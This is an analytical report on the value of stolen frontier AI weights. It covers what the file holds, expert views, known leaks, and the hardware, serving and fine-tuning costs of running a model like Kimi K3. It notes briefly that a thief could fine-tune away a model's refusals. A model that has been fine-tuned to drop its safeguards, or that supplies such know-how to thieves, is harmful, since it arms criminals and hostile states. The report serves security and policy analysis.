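# What a thief gains from stolen frontier AI weights, compared with recipes, data and compute

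## What is in a stolen model file, and what stays behind?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers set during its training. Together with the model's architecture, the plan of calculations that use those numbers, they determine what the model does. Developers store the weights as a file, which anyone with full access to it can copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (models at or near the highest capability of the time) on machines they control, and sell access to the models. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

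A thief who copied the weights of a closed frontier model would have the result of a very expensive process, but not the process itself. The theft's value therefore depends on how much the thief can do with the model as it is, and on how much it helps them make the next one before the stolen one is out of date.

### How developers make a frontier model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, estimates that three English words come to about four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, combines those lists with its weights through successive layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A long answer takes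 thousands of these passes, all using the same weights. Engineers use the word "inference" for running a finished model in this way.

Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text, often with images and other data, and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions.

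Post-training covers everything after that. Typically the developer first trains the base model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes largely from post-training.

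Pre-training and post-training change the same set of numbers, so post-training usually alters the values in the file but not its size. The stolen weights contain no log of the training steps, no list of the training texts, and no account of failed experiments, though an expert can infer some of the methods from the finished model.

In common formats each weight takes up one or two bytes, so a model file with a trillion weights is one or two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard disk. According to an answer to the forum question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a thief would see at least a list of tensors (blocks of numbers) with their sizes and probably a useful name for each. The thief could infer much of the architecture from that list. The rest, as RAND point out, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take with them.

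### What the developer has besides the file

The weights are one asset among several, and the others differ in how easily a thief could take them.

| Asset | What it consists of | Input or result | Can a thief copy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The learned numbers | Result | Yes, completely |
| Recipe | Architecture choices, data preparation, training schedule, post-training procedure | Input | In part: code and documents yes, unwritten know-how no |
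| Training data | Text, images, worked examples, tasks with their checks | Input | Yes, though the volume is large |
| Compute | Chips, data centres, electricity | Input, and needed again for inference | No; a thief must buy, rent or hijack it |
| People | Researchers and engineers | Input | No, but a rival can hire them |
| Serving systems | Software and machines that run the model for many users at once | Neither; they put the result to use | The software yes, the machines no |
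| Product | Applications, tools, customers, support | Neither; it surrounds the result | The code yes, the customers no |

Training data are the least exclusive of the inputs. RAND notes that developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. A rival can therefore assemble a good part of the same material without stealing anything. The recipe is spread across code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it, and some of it leaks through conversation. Federal prosecutors in California have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If the charge is true, the engineer was after know-how and didn't need the weights to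 get it.

### Immediate use and the capacity to build

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to its report on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's weights from "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, which are roughly the recipe. They argue that a frontier model's weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability". The holder can run the model, fine-tune it (train it a little further to change its behaviour or add a skill) and profit from it without doing any research. A recipe doesn't include a model, but they argue that it gives its holder a "generative advantage", because the methods apply to successive generations of models and the holder can adapt them to their own machines. They therefore judge some insights to be, in some respects, more valuable than any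 single model.

But a training recipe is of little use to a thief without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though such a thief might still sell it to a better-equipped buyer or use it to close one particular gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the score. A spy who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have gained nothing to deploy, but every language model the spy's employer was able to train from then on would have been much more usable.

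This argument rests on the nature of the two assets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expressly do not try to measure the loss from the theft of any particular insight. The distinction is also less clear than the two labels suggest. "Immediate" applies only if the thief has machines large enough to run the model and people who can get it working. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also concede in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Still, the distinction explains why two well-informed people can value the same file very differently.

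Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report and a co-author of its sequel, described the weights in a podcast interview as the culmination of all the costly things that go into a model (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The compute to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding talent and infrastructure. Running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a rate at which $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Nevo said a thief would still need some compute, some machine-learning skill and perhaps details of the architecture, but called these "fairly small potatoes".

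*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that a thief would bypass the underlying research entirely and that a rival country could wipe out years of technological disadvantage. The thief would bypass the research behind the stolen model, but would still have to research and train its successor like anyone else.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was mainly concerned with the ability to build successor models. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not help the Chinese government much, and that the methods laboratories were then developing needed protection sooner than the weights did. He made an exception for a model that could do the work of an AI researcher. He argued that a state that stole one could immediately use it for AI research, even if the state was far behind, and that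 the American lead would vanish.

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, is more sceptical. Banerjee expects the weights to reveal the architecture "but not much else", and doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. A buyer would also have little reason to pay much for the file if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Banerjee too makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

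Much of the disagreement is about who the thief is and what they want. Nevo worries most about someone who uses a model to do something terrible, and one working copy is enough for that, even if the developer has a better model a few months later. Aschenbrenner has in mind a state that wants to build the best AI in the world, and one working copy of an ordinary model would help it only modestly. Aschenbrenner and Banerjee agree that RAND's distinction fails for a model that can do AI research, because such a model is a deployable capability that also produces new recipes. The value of a model's weights therefore depends on how close the model is to being able to do AI research, which is an empirical question.

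### Leaks, break-ins and the public record

In two well-known incidents, developers lost control of their models' weights. In early 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a Meta language model at or close to the frontier of its day, on the internet. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had been giving the model to more or less anyone who asked and planned to open it up anyway. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It came from the French company Mistral and was close to Mistral Medium, a model the company sold through its servers. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a client. He suggested that the uploader might consider giving credit, but did not demand the file's removal.

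In both cases, the developer had handed out copies freely and someone with a copy passed it on, which is very different from the theft that worries security specialists. The incidents show that such a release can't be undone. But because everyone received the file at the same moment, they don't show what a single party holding it in secret would gain.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a state that had stolen a frontier model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know. New laws in California, New York and Illinois don't force developers to disclose every theft either. They require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but *When Reporting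 an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four categories in the shared definition require actual harm. A California Assembly analysis of that state's bill lists the theft of a frontier model's weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so under that definition a developer would not have to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service that injured no one.

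News coverage sometimes blurs the line between stealing a model and using one without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and restricted it to a small group of organisations. *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location using leaked knowledge of the company's past practices. Despite the word "leaked" in that headline, nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters it had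 no evidence that the access reached beyond one vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems.

People who use a hosted model without permission depend on someone else's machines, and lose access when the owner finds them and shuts them out. A thief who has copied the weights file still has it after the owner discovers the theft. Extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, which American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing in September 2026, is different from both. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) does not describe that accusation as one of stealing weights.

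### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

With no known theft to study, most of the evidence on what a thief could do comes from open-weight models. Their developers release the weights, which a thief would have to steal, but usually keep back much of the rest, including the training data, most of the code that produced the model, the failed experiments and the staff. Outsiders run these models, alter them, try to work out how the developers built them and try to build on them, and many publish what they find. If thousands of capable people with the weights of a strong model cannot do something, a thief with the weights of a similar model probably cannot either.

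In some ways, the comparison with open-weight models overstates what a thief could do with stolen weights. An open-weight model normally comes with documentation, code to run it and instructions for use. Companies and volunteers adapt popular inference software to it, make compressed versions for smaller machines and answer one another's questions in public. A stolen file may work only with the developer's in-house software, and a thief who asks for help on a public forum reveals the theft. A thief also has only one team, whereas the published successes with open-weight models are the best of a great many attempts by different groups.

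Other differences favor the thief. A thief who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets as well, as Banerjee remarks, and would then know more about the model than any outsider knows about an open one. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a stolen model may do things that no open model has yet done. An open model also gives no one an advantage over rivals, since they can download it too. Open-weight models are therefore a fair guide to what a thief can do with the file, but they reveal little about the value of being the only outsider who has it.

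## What hardware and engineering does it take to run a stolen frontier model?

To use stolen weights, a thief must load them onto chips that can run the model. Kimi K3 is a good guide to how many chips that takes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published K3's weights on July 27, 2026, and outsiders have since run the model on several kinds of chip and posted their measurements. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol in the company's own tests but beat the other models tested.

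### From the file to an answer

Running a model starts with copying its weights from disk into the chips' memory. No single chip can hold a model as large as K3, so engineers divide the weights among several chips, which exchange intermediate results over fast links. In a post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one user described setting up K3 on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. Loading took about 11 minutes, and the model was ready to answer after 13.

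The model then reads the prompt, a step called prefill. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel, and the speed depends mainly on how much arithmetic the chips can do. Next the model writes the answer one token at a time, a step called decode. For each token, the chips must fetch the weights from memory again, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so decode speed depends mostly on how fast the memory is.

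The model processes each token using the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. To avoid repeating calculations, the software stores a set of numbers for each earlier token in an attention cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, and every conversation needs its own.

Chips can fetch a weight once and use it for many conversations at the same time, so a server can write a hundred answers together in much less time than it would take to write them one by one. This is called batching, and it is the main reason large operators pay so much less per token than small ones. The memory left over for caches limits the size of the batch.

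### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer has 896 small blocks of weights, called experts, where a conventional model has one large block that handles every token. A router picks 16 experts for each token, and two further experts handle every token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, each token passes through 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%.

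This design saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be ready in the chips. The memory needed is:

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + attention cache

Moonshot stored most of K3's weights in four bits each, or half a byte. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the published file is 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference is a scaling factor that the four-bit format attaches to every group of 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. The rest comes from components Moonshot left at higher precision, including the attention layers and the shared experts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The dimensions on that page imply that the routed experts hold about 2.72 trillion weights, which take up 1.45 terabytes. Another 55 billion or so weights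 at 16 bits each add 0.11 terabytes, for a total of 1.56.

A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for the 1.4 terabytes from the simple calculation, but the extra 160 gigabytes make the real file slightly too large to fit. Spheron, a cloud company, warns that a server with eight Nvidia B200s cannot load K3.

SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a widely used open-source program for running models, gives these numbers of chips for the basic set-up:

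| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy of K3 | Total memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2.3 TB |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | 2.3 TB |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3.1 TB |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2.3 TB |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2.6 TB |

Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but that advice is for running a busy service. *Kimi K3*, the guide for the rival open-source program vLLM, also gives a minimum of eight of the largest chips and recommends several servers for production traffic.

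K3's cache is small for a model of its size because only 24 of its 93 layers store something for every token. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size, however long the text. On the 16 H200s, the cache took about 27 kilobytes per token, so a prompt of the maximum length, a million tokens, would need nearly 30 gigabytes. Each chip had only about 8 gigabytes to spare and kept its own copy of the cache. The whole system could therefore hold only about 309,000 tokens at once, shared among all its users, so a thief with this minimum hardware could run K3 but not use prompts of the maximum length.

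OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their models, and a stolen one could be larger than K3 or stored at more bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes and need 20 B300s, not counting memory for the cache. A thief could compress a 16-bit model to four bits per weight, but it might lose some quality. Moonshot avoided much of that loss by training K3 to tolerate the four-bit format.

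### One copy, a team and ten thousand agents

The Chinese developer DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip when it published the costs of its service in early 2025, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. Newer chips cost more, so $4 an hour per chip is a more cautious assumption for K3.

At that rent, one copy of K3 on 16 H200s costs about $1,500 a day. The user who tried this set-up measured 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and 147 per second for 54 requests together, and the total was still rising. At the higher rate, the machine would produce nearly 13 million tokens a day, or more than nine million English words. A small company could also afford to buy the chips. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a commentary for Chinese businesses tempted by the free download, prices the 64 recommended chips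 at about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million, so 16 would cost about $600,000. The commentary calls even this sort of sum out of reach for ordinary people and small firms, which is fair for a business that could buy access from Moonshot instead, but it is little money for a criminal group or an intelligence service that wants a model nobody else controls.

A team of a hundred engineers who each keep two agents busy would need somewhat more. In SGLang's tests on eight B300s, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the memory for K3's running summaries limited the server to between 60 and 101 requests at once, depending on the settings. The team's two hundred agents would then need two to four such servers, or 16 to 32 chips, costing about $1,500 to $3,000 a day. The team would need more chips if the agents worked with long documents, and fewer if they spent much of their time waiting for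 other programs. Moonshot's recommended 64 chips would be ample, and 快刀青衣 puts their power consumption at about 45 kilowatts, which is far beyond a household's supply but modest for an office building.

Ten thousand agents at the same ratio would need 800 to 1,300 chips, which would draw one to two megawatts, cost around $100,000 a day and require a data centre with suitable power, cooling and networks. A better-engineered service could manage with fewer. DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens over 24 hours in February 2025, The Decoder reported. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* puts the output speed at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, so DeepSeek was generating more than 90,000 answers at once on average. Its bill of $87,072, at $2 per chip-hour, implies about 1,800 chips, each handling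 about 50 answers at once. K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's models did, so the same chips would handle fewer answers at once.

The number of agents a thief can run depends far more on the thief's chips than on the stolen weights. A state or a large technology company already has thousands of suitable chips, but it would have to take them from other work. DeepSeek faced the same choice on a small scale. The Decoder reports that it used all its servers for customers by day and moved some to research and training at night.

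Nevo's 2024 figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, still holds for large operators. DeepSeek's daily bill works out to 52 cents per million tokens written, including the cost of reading the prompts. For K3, SGLang reports about 3,000 tokens per second per chip in a test on 64 chips, or about 37 cents per million tokens at $4 per chip-hour. However, its guide does not separate tokens read from tokens written, and written ones cost several times as much. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens written, $3 per million read, and 30 cents per million read from a cache. At DeepSeek's mix of the three, in which more than half of the input came from the cache, even these retail prices average about $4.40 per million, just below Nevo's figure.

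A thief with one lightly used copy pays far more per token. At 147 tokens per second, the 16 H200s cost about $120 per million tokens generated, and more than $1,000 if they handle only one request at a time. That matters little to a thief who needs a few million tokens, but a great deal to one who wants to compete with the developer or replace a large workforce. Models also generate more tokens per task than they did in 2024. K3 always reasons at length before it answers, and an agent may repeat this many times, so a task can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

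### How hard it is to serve a model well

The H200 user's system also ran far below the hardware's theoretical speed. To write one token for one request, the chips must fetch about 140 gigabytes of K3's weights. Sixteen H200s can together read about 77 terabytes per second from memory, enough for more than 500 tokens per second, but the user got 16.8. No real system reaches the theoretical limit, because the chips must exchange results in each of the 93 layers and spend much of the time waiting for one another. The user mainly blamed K3's four-bit number format. H200s cannot calculate in it directly, so the software must first unpack the weights.

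DeepSeek got much better results by dividing up the work carefully. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe how the company runs V3 and R1, which each have 671 billion parameters and use 37 billion per token. One group of 32 chips reads prompts and a separate group of 144 writes answers, so a long new prompt doesn't hold up answers already under way. For each layer, a chip in the writing group holds only two of the experts that the router chooses from, plus a shared one. This leaves most of its memory free for caches, which allows very large batches. The router picks some experts more often than others, so DeepSeek keeps 32 duplicates to spread the load. It also splits each batch in half, so the chips can process one half while sending the results of the other.

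Outsiders nearly matched this within about two months. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports the SGLang team's attempt on 96 Nvidia H100s. The team came within 5.6% of DeepSeek's own measurements for processing input, assuming a perfectly balanced load. It came within 6.6% for generating output, but it simulated one of DeepSeek's techniques, drafting more than one token at a time, instead of running it. A simpler method, which splits every block of weights across the chips, produced only a fifth as much output on the same machines.

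This is encouraging for a thief, but the SGLang team had a lot of help. DeepSeek had published its design, released measurements to aim for, and given away the software that moves tokens between chips, does the experts' arithmetic and balances the load. A thief would get equivalent help only by stealing the serving code along with the weights. A thief without that code could still use the general techniques, which are now public, but would have to work out whatever is specific to the stolen model.

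vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) mentions several of K3's many peculiarities, including a new kind of attention, four-bit experts, cache management and the handling of very long texts, all of which had to work together in one program. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) described how Moonshot, Nvidia, AMD and the vLLM developers were already integrating and testing the model. Umans, a small provider with no agreement with Moonshot and no advance briefing, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it served K3 on the day of the release using only the public download and open-source programs. Umans was like a thief in having only a file and its own machines, but the programs could run K3 that day because others had spent weeks working on them with Moonshot's help.

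First attempts can be very inefficient. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in inference performance within 26 days for a later DeepSeek model. Chip makers and a large community helped with that work, and a thief's engineers would lack such help. To run a single copy, they could skip most of the optimization and accept a slow model. To run ten thousand agents without the fivefold gain that the SGLang team measured, they would need five thousand chips instead of one thousand.

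The H200 user first tried vLLM but gave up because each chip held 130 gigabytes of weights instead of 98, and doubling the number of chips barely helped. That fault was obvious, but others are hard to notice. vLLM's guide warns that a mismatch between two settings on AMD chips can corrupt K3's output without any error message. A thief who had stolen a publicly available model could catch such faults by comparing its answers with those from the developer's own service. With an unreleased model, the thief would have nothing to compare against and might mistake a damaged model for a mediocre one.

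### Models built for other chips

Google runs its Gemini models on its own TPU chips, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. A thief may have neither TPUs nor Trainium chips. The weights themselves aren't specific to any chip, because they are only numbers, and the same multiplications give almost the same results on any hardware. For example, Google trains its open-weight Gemma models on TPUs, and people routinely run them on Nvidia chips, although those models are small and come with code for running on Nvidia chips.

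Other parts of the system do depend on the chip. Each new type of chip needs its own kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation very efficiently. Engineers also have to divide the model differently if the chips have less memory or slower links, and convert the weights if the chips can't calculate in the original number format.

The most detailed public account of moving a model to different hardware is a paper by Zuo and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. DeepSeek had built the model for Nvidia hardware and an eight-bit floating-point format. The team converted the weights to eight-bit integers, rewrote the main operations, and designed new ways for the chips to exchange data. To generate answers, they used 160 chips with two processors each and put one expert on each processor. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model did about as well as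 DeepSeek's official service.

Other teams have published results for the same family of models on other Nvidia chips. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) covers the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) covers a much newer one. Dividing the figures for whole servers by their eight chips gives this comparison:

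| Chip | Tokens read per second per chip | Tokens written per second per chip | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,100 | 700 | LMSYS |
| Nvidia H800 (DeepSeek's own service) | 4,000 | 1,850 | Zuo and colleagues |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 6,700 | 1,900 | Zuo and colleagues |
| Nvidia H100 | 6,500 | 2,800 | LMSYS |
| Nvidia GB200 | 26,200 | 13,400 | LMSYS |

The comparison is rough because the H100 and GB200 tests used prompts of about 2,000 tokens and the H20 and Ascend tests about 4,000, while DeepSeek's figures come from real traffic. The results also depend on how fast each user's answer has to appear. Zuo and colleagues got 1,943 tokens per second from each chip when every user had to receive at least 20 per second, but only 538 when that minimum was more than tripled. Still, the Ascend chips clearly did about as well as DeepSeek's H800s, so a determined team can move a frontier-sized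 model to a rival's hardware without a severe loss of throughput.

That team was strong. The paper has 46 authors, from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, and Huawei designed the chips, the network between them and the basic software. They also had DeepSeek's full description of the model's architecture. It is hard to say how much longer the job would take a thief who bought the chips and had to infer parts of the architecture from the stolen file.

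By mid-2026 the work had at least become routine for open models. 智东西's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026) reported that Huawei's software supported K3 on the day of its release, and that another company got the model running that day on large systems of the older Ascend 910C. Moonshot's announcement also suggests that AI models now do much of this engineering. According to the company, an early version of K3 did most of its team's kernel optimization late in the project. Moonshot also gave several models up to 24 hours each to rewrite kernels for Nvidia's H200 and for another manufacturer's chip, and K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5. These are a developer's tests of its own product, and speeding up four kernels is much easier than moving a whole model to new hardware. But a thief who got a strong model running slowly could use it to write software that would run it faster.

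## How far can a thief adapt the model, and at what cost?

A thief who has the stolen model running may want to change it. A company might want it to work with in-house software, and a criminal would want it to stop refusing requests. Fine-tuning can do both for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, the thief continues training the whole model on new examples. As in pretraining, the software adjusts every weight after each batch. It first works backward through the layers to calculate a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's prediction error. An optimiser, usually an algorithm called Adam, then uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

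Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has the same dimensions as W. Only B and A change during training. B starts out as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

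The saving depends on the width of B, called the rank. For a matrix with n_in columns and n_out rows, full fine-tuning trains n_in × n_out parameters, while LoRA with rank r trains r × (n_in + n_out). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. If the matrix is square, full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters, while LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256. But every row of BA is a mixture of the eight rows of A, so LoRA can make only a limited range of changes to W.

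*LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) introduced the method and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Compared with full fine-tuning, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three, and the results were about as good.

### How much memory training needs

Full fine-tuning with Adam takes much more memory than running the model, because Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each average.

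Training all 2.8 trillion weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 45 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per weight. That would fill 156 of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte B300 chips, before counting the intermediate results kept for the backward pass. Eight of these chips are enough to run K3. Engineers can reduce the 16 bytes by storing some of the numbers less precisely, but not to anywhere near the half-byte per weight of K3's published file.

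LoRA needs gradients, averages and precise copies only for the adapter. An adapter with 1% as many parameters as K3 would have 28 billion, which would take up 0.45 terabytes at 16 bytes each. Adding K3's 1.56 terabytes brings the total to about 2 terabytes, which fits in the 2.3 terabytes of memory on eight B300s but leaves little room for long texts.

LoRA also reduces the computing needed to slightly more than two-thirds of what full fine-tuning takes, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to calculate the output, another N² to pass the error back to the previous layer, and N² more to calculate the gradients of the matrix's own weights. LoRA skips nearly all of the third step.

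### When LoRA is good enough

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The two methods learned equally well from small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked-out reasoning, provided that the adapters were large enough for the data and were attached to all the layers, including the large blocks or experts that hold most of the weights. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, which Hu and colleagues had recommended, did noticeably worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters. When the data exceeded an adapter's capacity, LoRA kept learning, but less efficiently than full fine-tuning.

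That limit is unlikely to constrain a thief with a very large model. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored up to 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. By this rough count, a 28-billion-parameter adapter could hold more than 50 billion tokens, a thousand times as many as in a typical fine-tuning job. Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because each attempt at a task may yield only about one bit of information. In the company's tests on mathematics problems, an adapter of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

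Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the models it tested were far smaller than K3. But Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the result with about 67% of the compute, and Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, reports that the Hugging Face team did reproduce it. The original article also includes some know-how that a thief would otherwise need to find by trial and error. For example, the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning across 14 models.

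### What a training run costs

Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models without handling any chips. In late 2025 the company opened it to everyone and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. Within a year the largest model on offer was Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same size as K3. The prices below come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, as of October 2026. The last column gives the cost of training on 50 million tokens, which Huynh equates to 10,000 to 15,000 examples, each used a few times.

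| Model | Parameters | Maximum length of text | Price per million tokens | 50 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 256,000 tokens | $32.00 | $1,600 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 128,000 tokens | $15.40 | $770 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32,000 tokens | $4.84 | $242 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 256,000 tokens | $14.58 | $729 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 64,000 tokens | $6.60 | $330 |

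Together AI, a competitor, charged $3 to $100 per million tokens for the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen families in July 2026, according to Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026). At those rates, the same 50 million tokens would cost $150 to $5,000.

A thief couldn't use these services, because they train only the models on their own lists, and uploading a stolen model would reveal the theft. But the computing is cheap on the thief's own chips. LoRA takes about four operations per active parameter for each token, so training a model like K3 on 50 million tokens takes 4 × 104 billion × 50 million, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A B300 can in theory do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At a twentieth of that speed, eight chips would finish in a little over seven hours, which would cost about $230 if each chip rents for $4 an hour.

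A well-funded thief could also afford full fine-tuning. Renting 160 chips at the same price costs about $15,000 a day. Fireworks AI, which rents chips with software for customers' own training methods, charges from $8 per chip-hour, or about $31,000 a day for 160 chips.

These sums leave out the engineers, who probably cost more than the chips. Serving software has no code for the backward pass, so a thief who took it along with the weights would still have to write or adapt a training program for the model's architecture, which volunteers and companies soon publish for an open model. Training examples also cost money, especially if experts have to write them, and the first few attempts may fail. Even so, a thief who can afford to run a frontier model can afford to fine-tune it.

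### What a small amount of training can change

Fine-tuning works best when the model already has most of the ability the thief wants. A few thousand examples can teach it a house style, the vocabulary and document formats of a narrow field, or the commands of a particular program. They can also make it much better at a language it partly learned in pretraining. Huynh similarly considers fine-tuning suitable for following instructions, changing style, and adapting to a new field with a modest amount of data.

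Broad new knowledge is much harder to add. According to Thinking Machines, developers pretrain leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, and 50 million tokens is only 0.0005% of even 10 trillion. At that scale, fine-tuning a model that had seen almost nothing about a subject would probably teach it the facts in the examples but not much of the surrounding understanding. General reasoning is also hard to add. Examples of one kind of problem mostly improve the model's answers to that kind, and developers get broader gains from reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of them.

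A thief with a strong model may not need to train it on new knowledge. The model can already reason, and for many purposes the thief can put the relevant documents into the prompt instead. Adding a great deal of knowledge requires continued pretraining, which takes far more data and compute and is closer to building a new model.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this problem gets worse with longer pretraining. They fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the later snapshots were always better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the snapshot from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about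 2% lower on a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token snapshot then performed about as well as one from 1.5 trillion.

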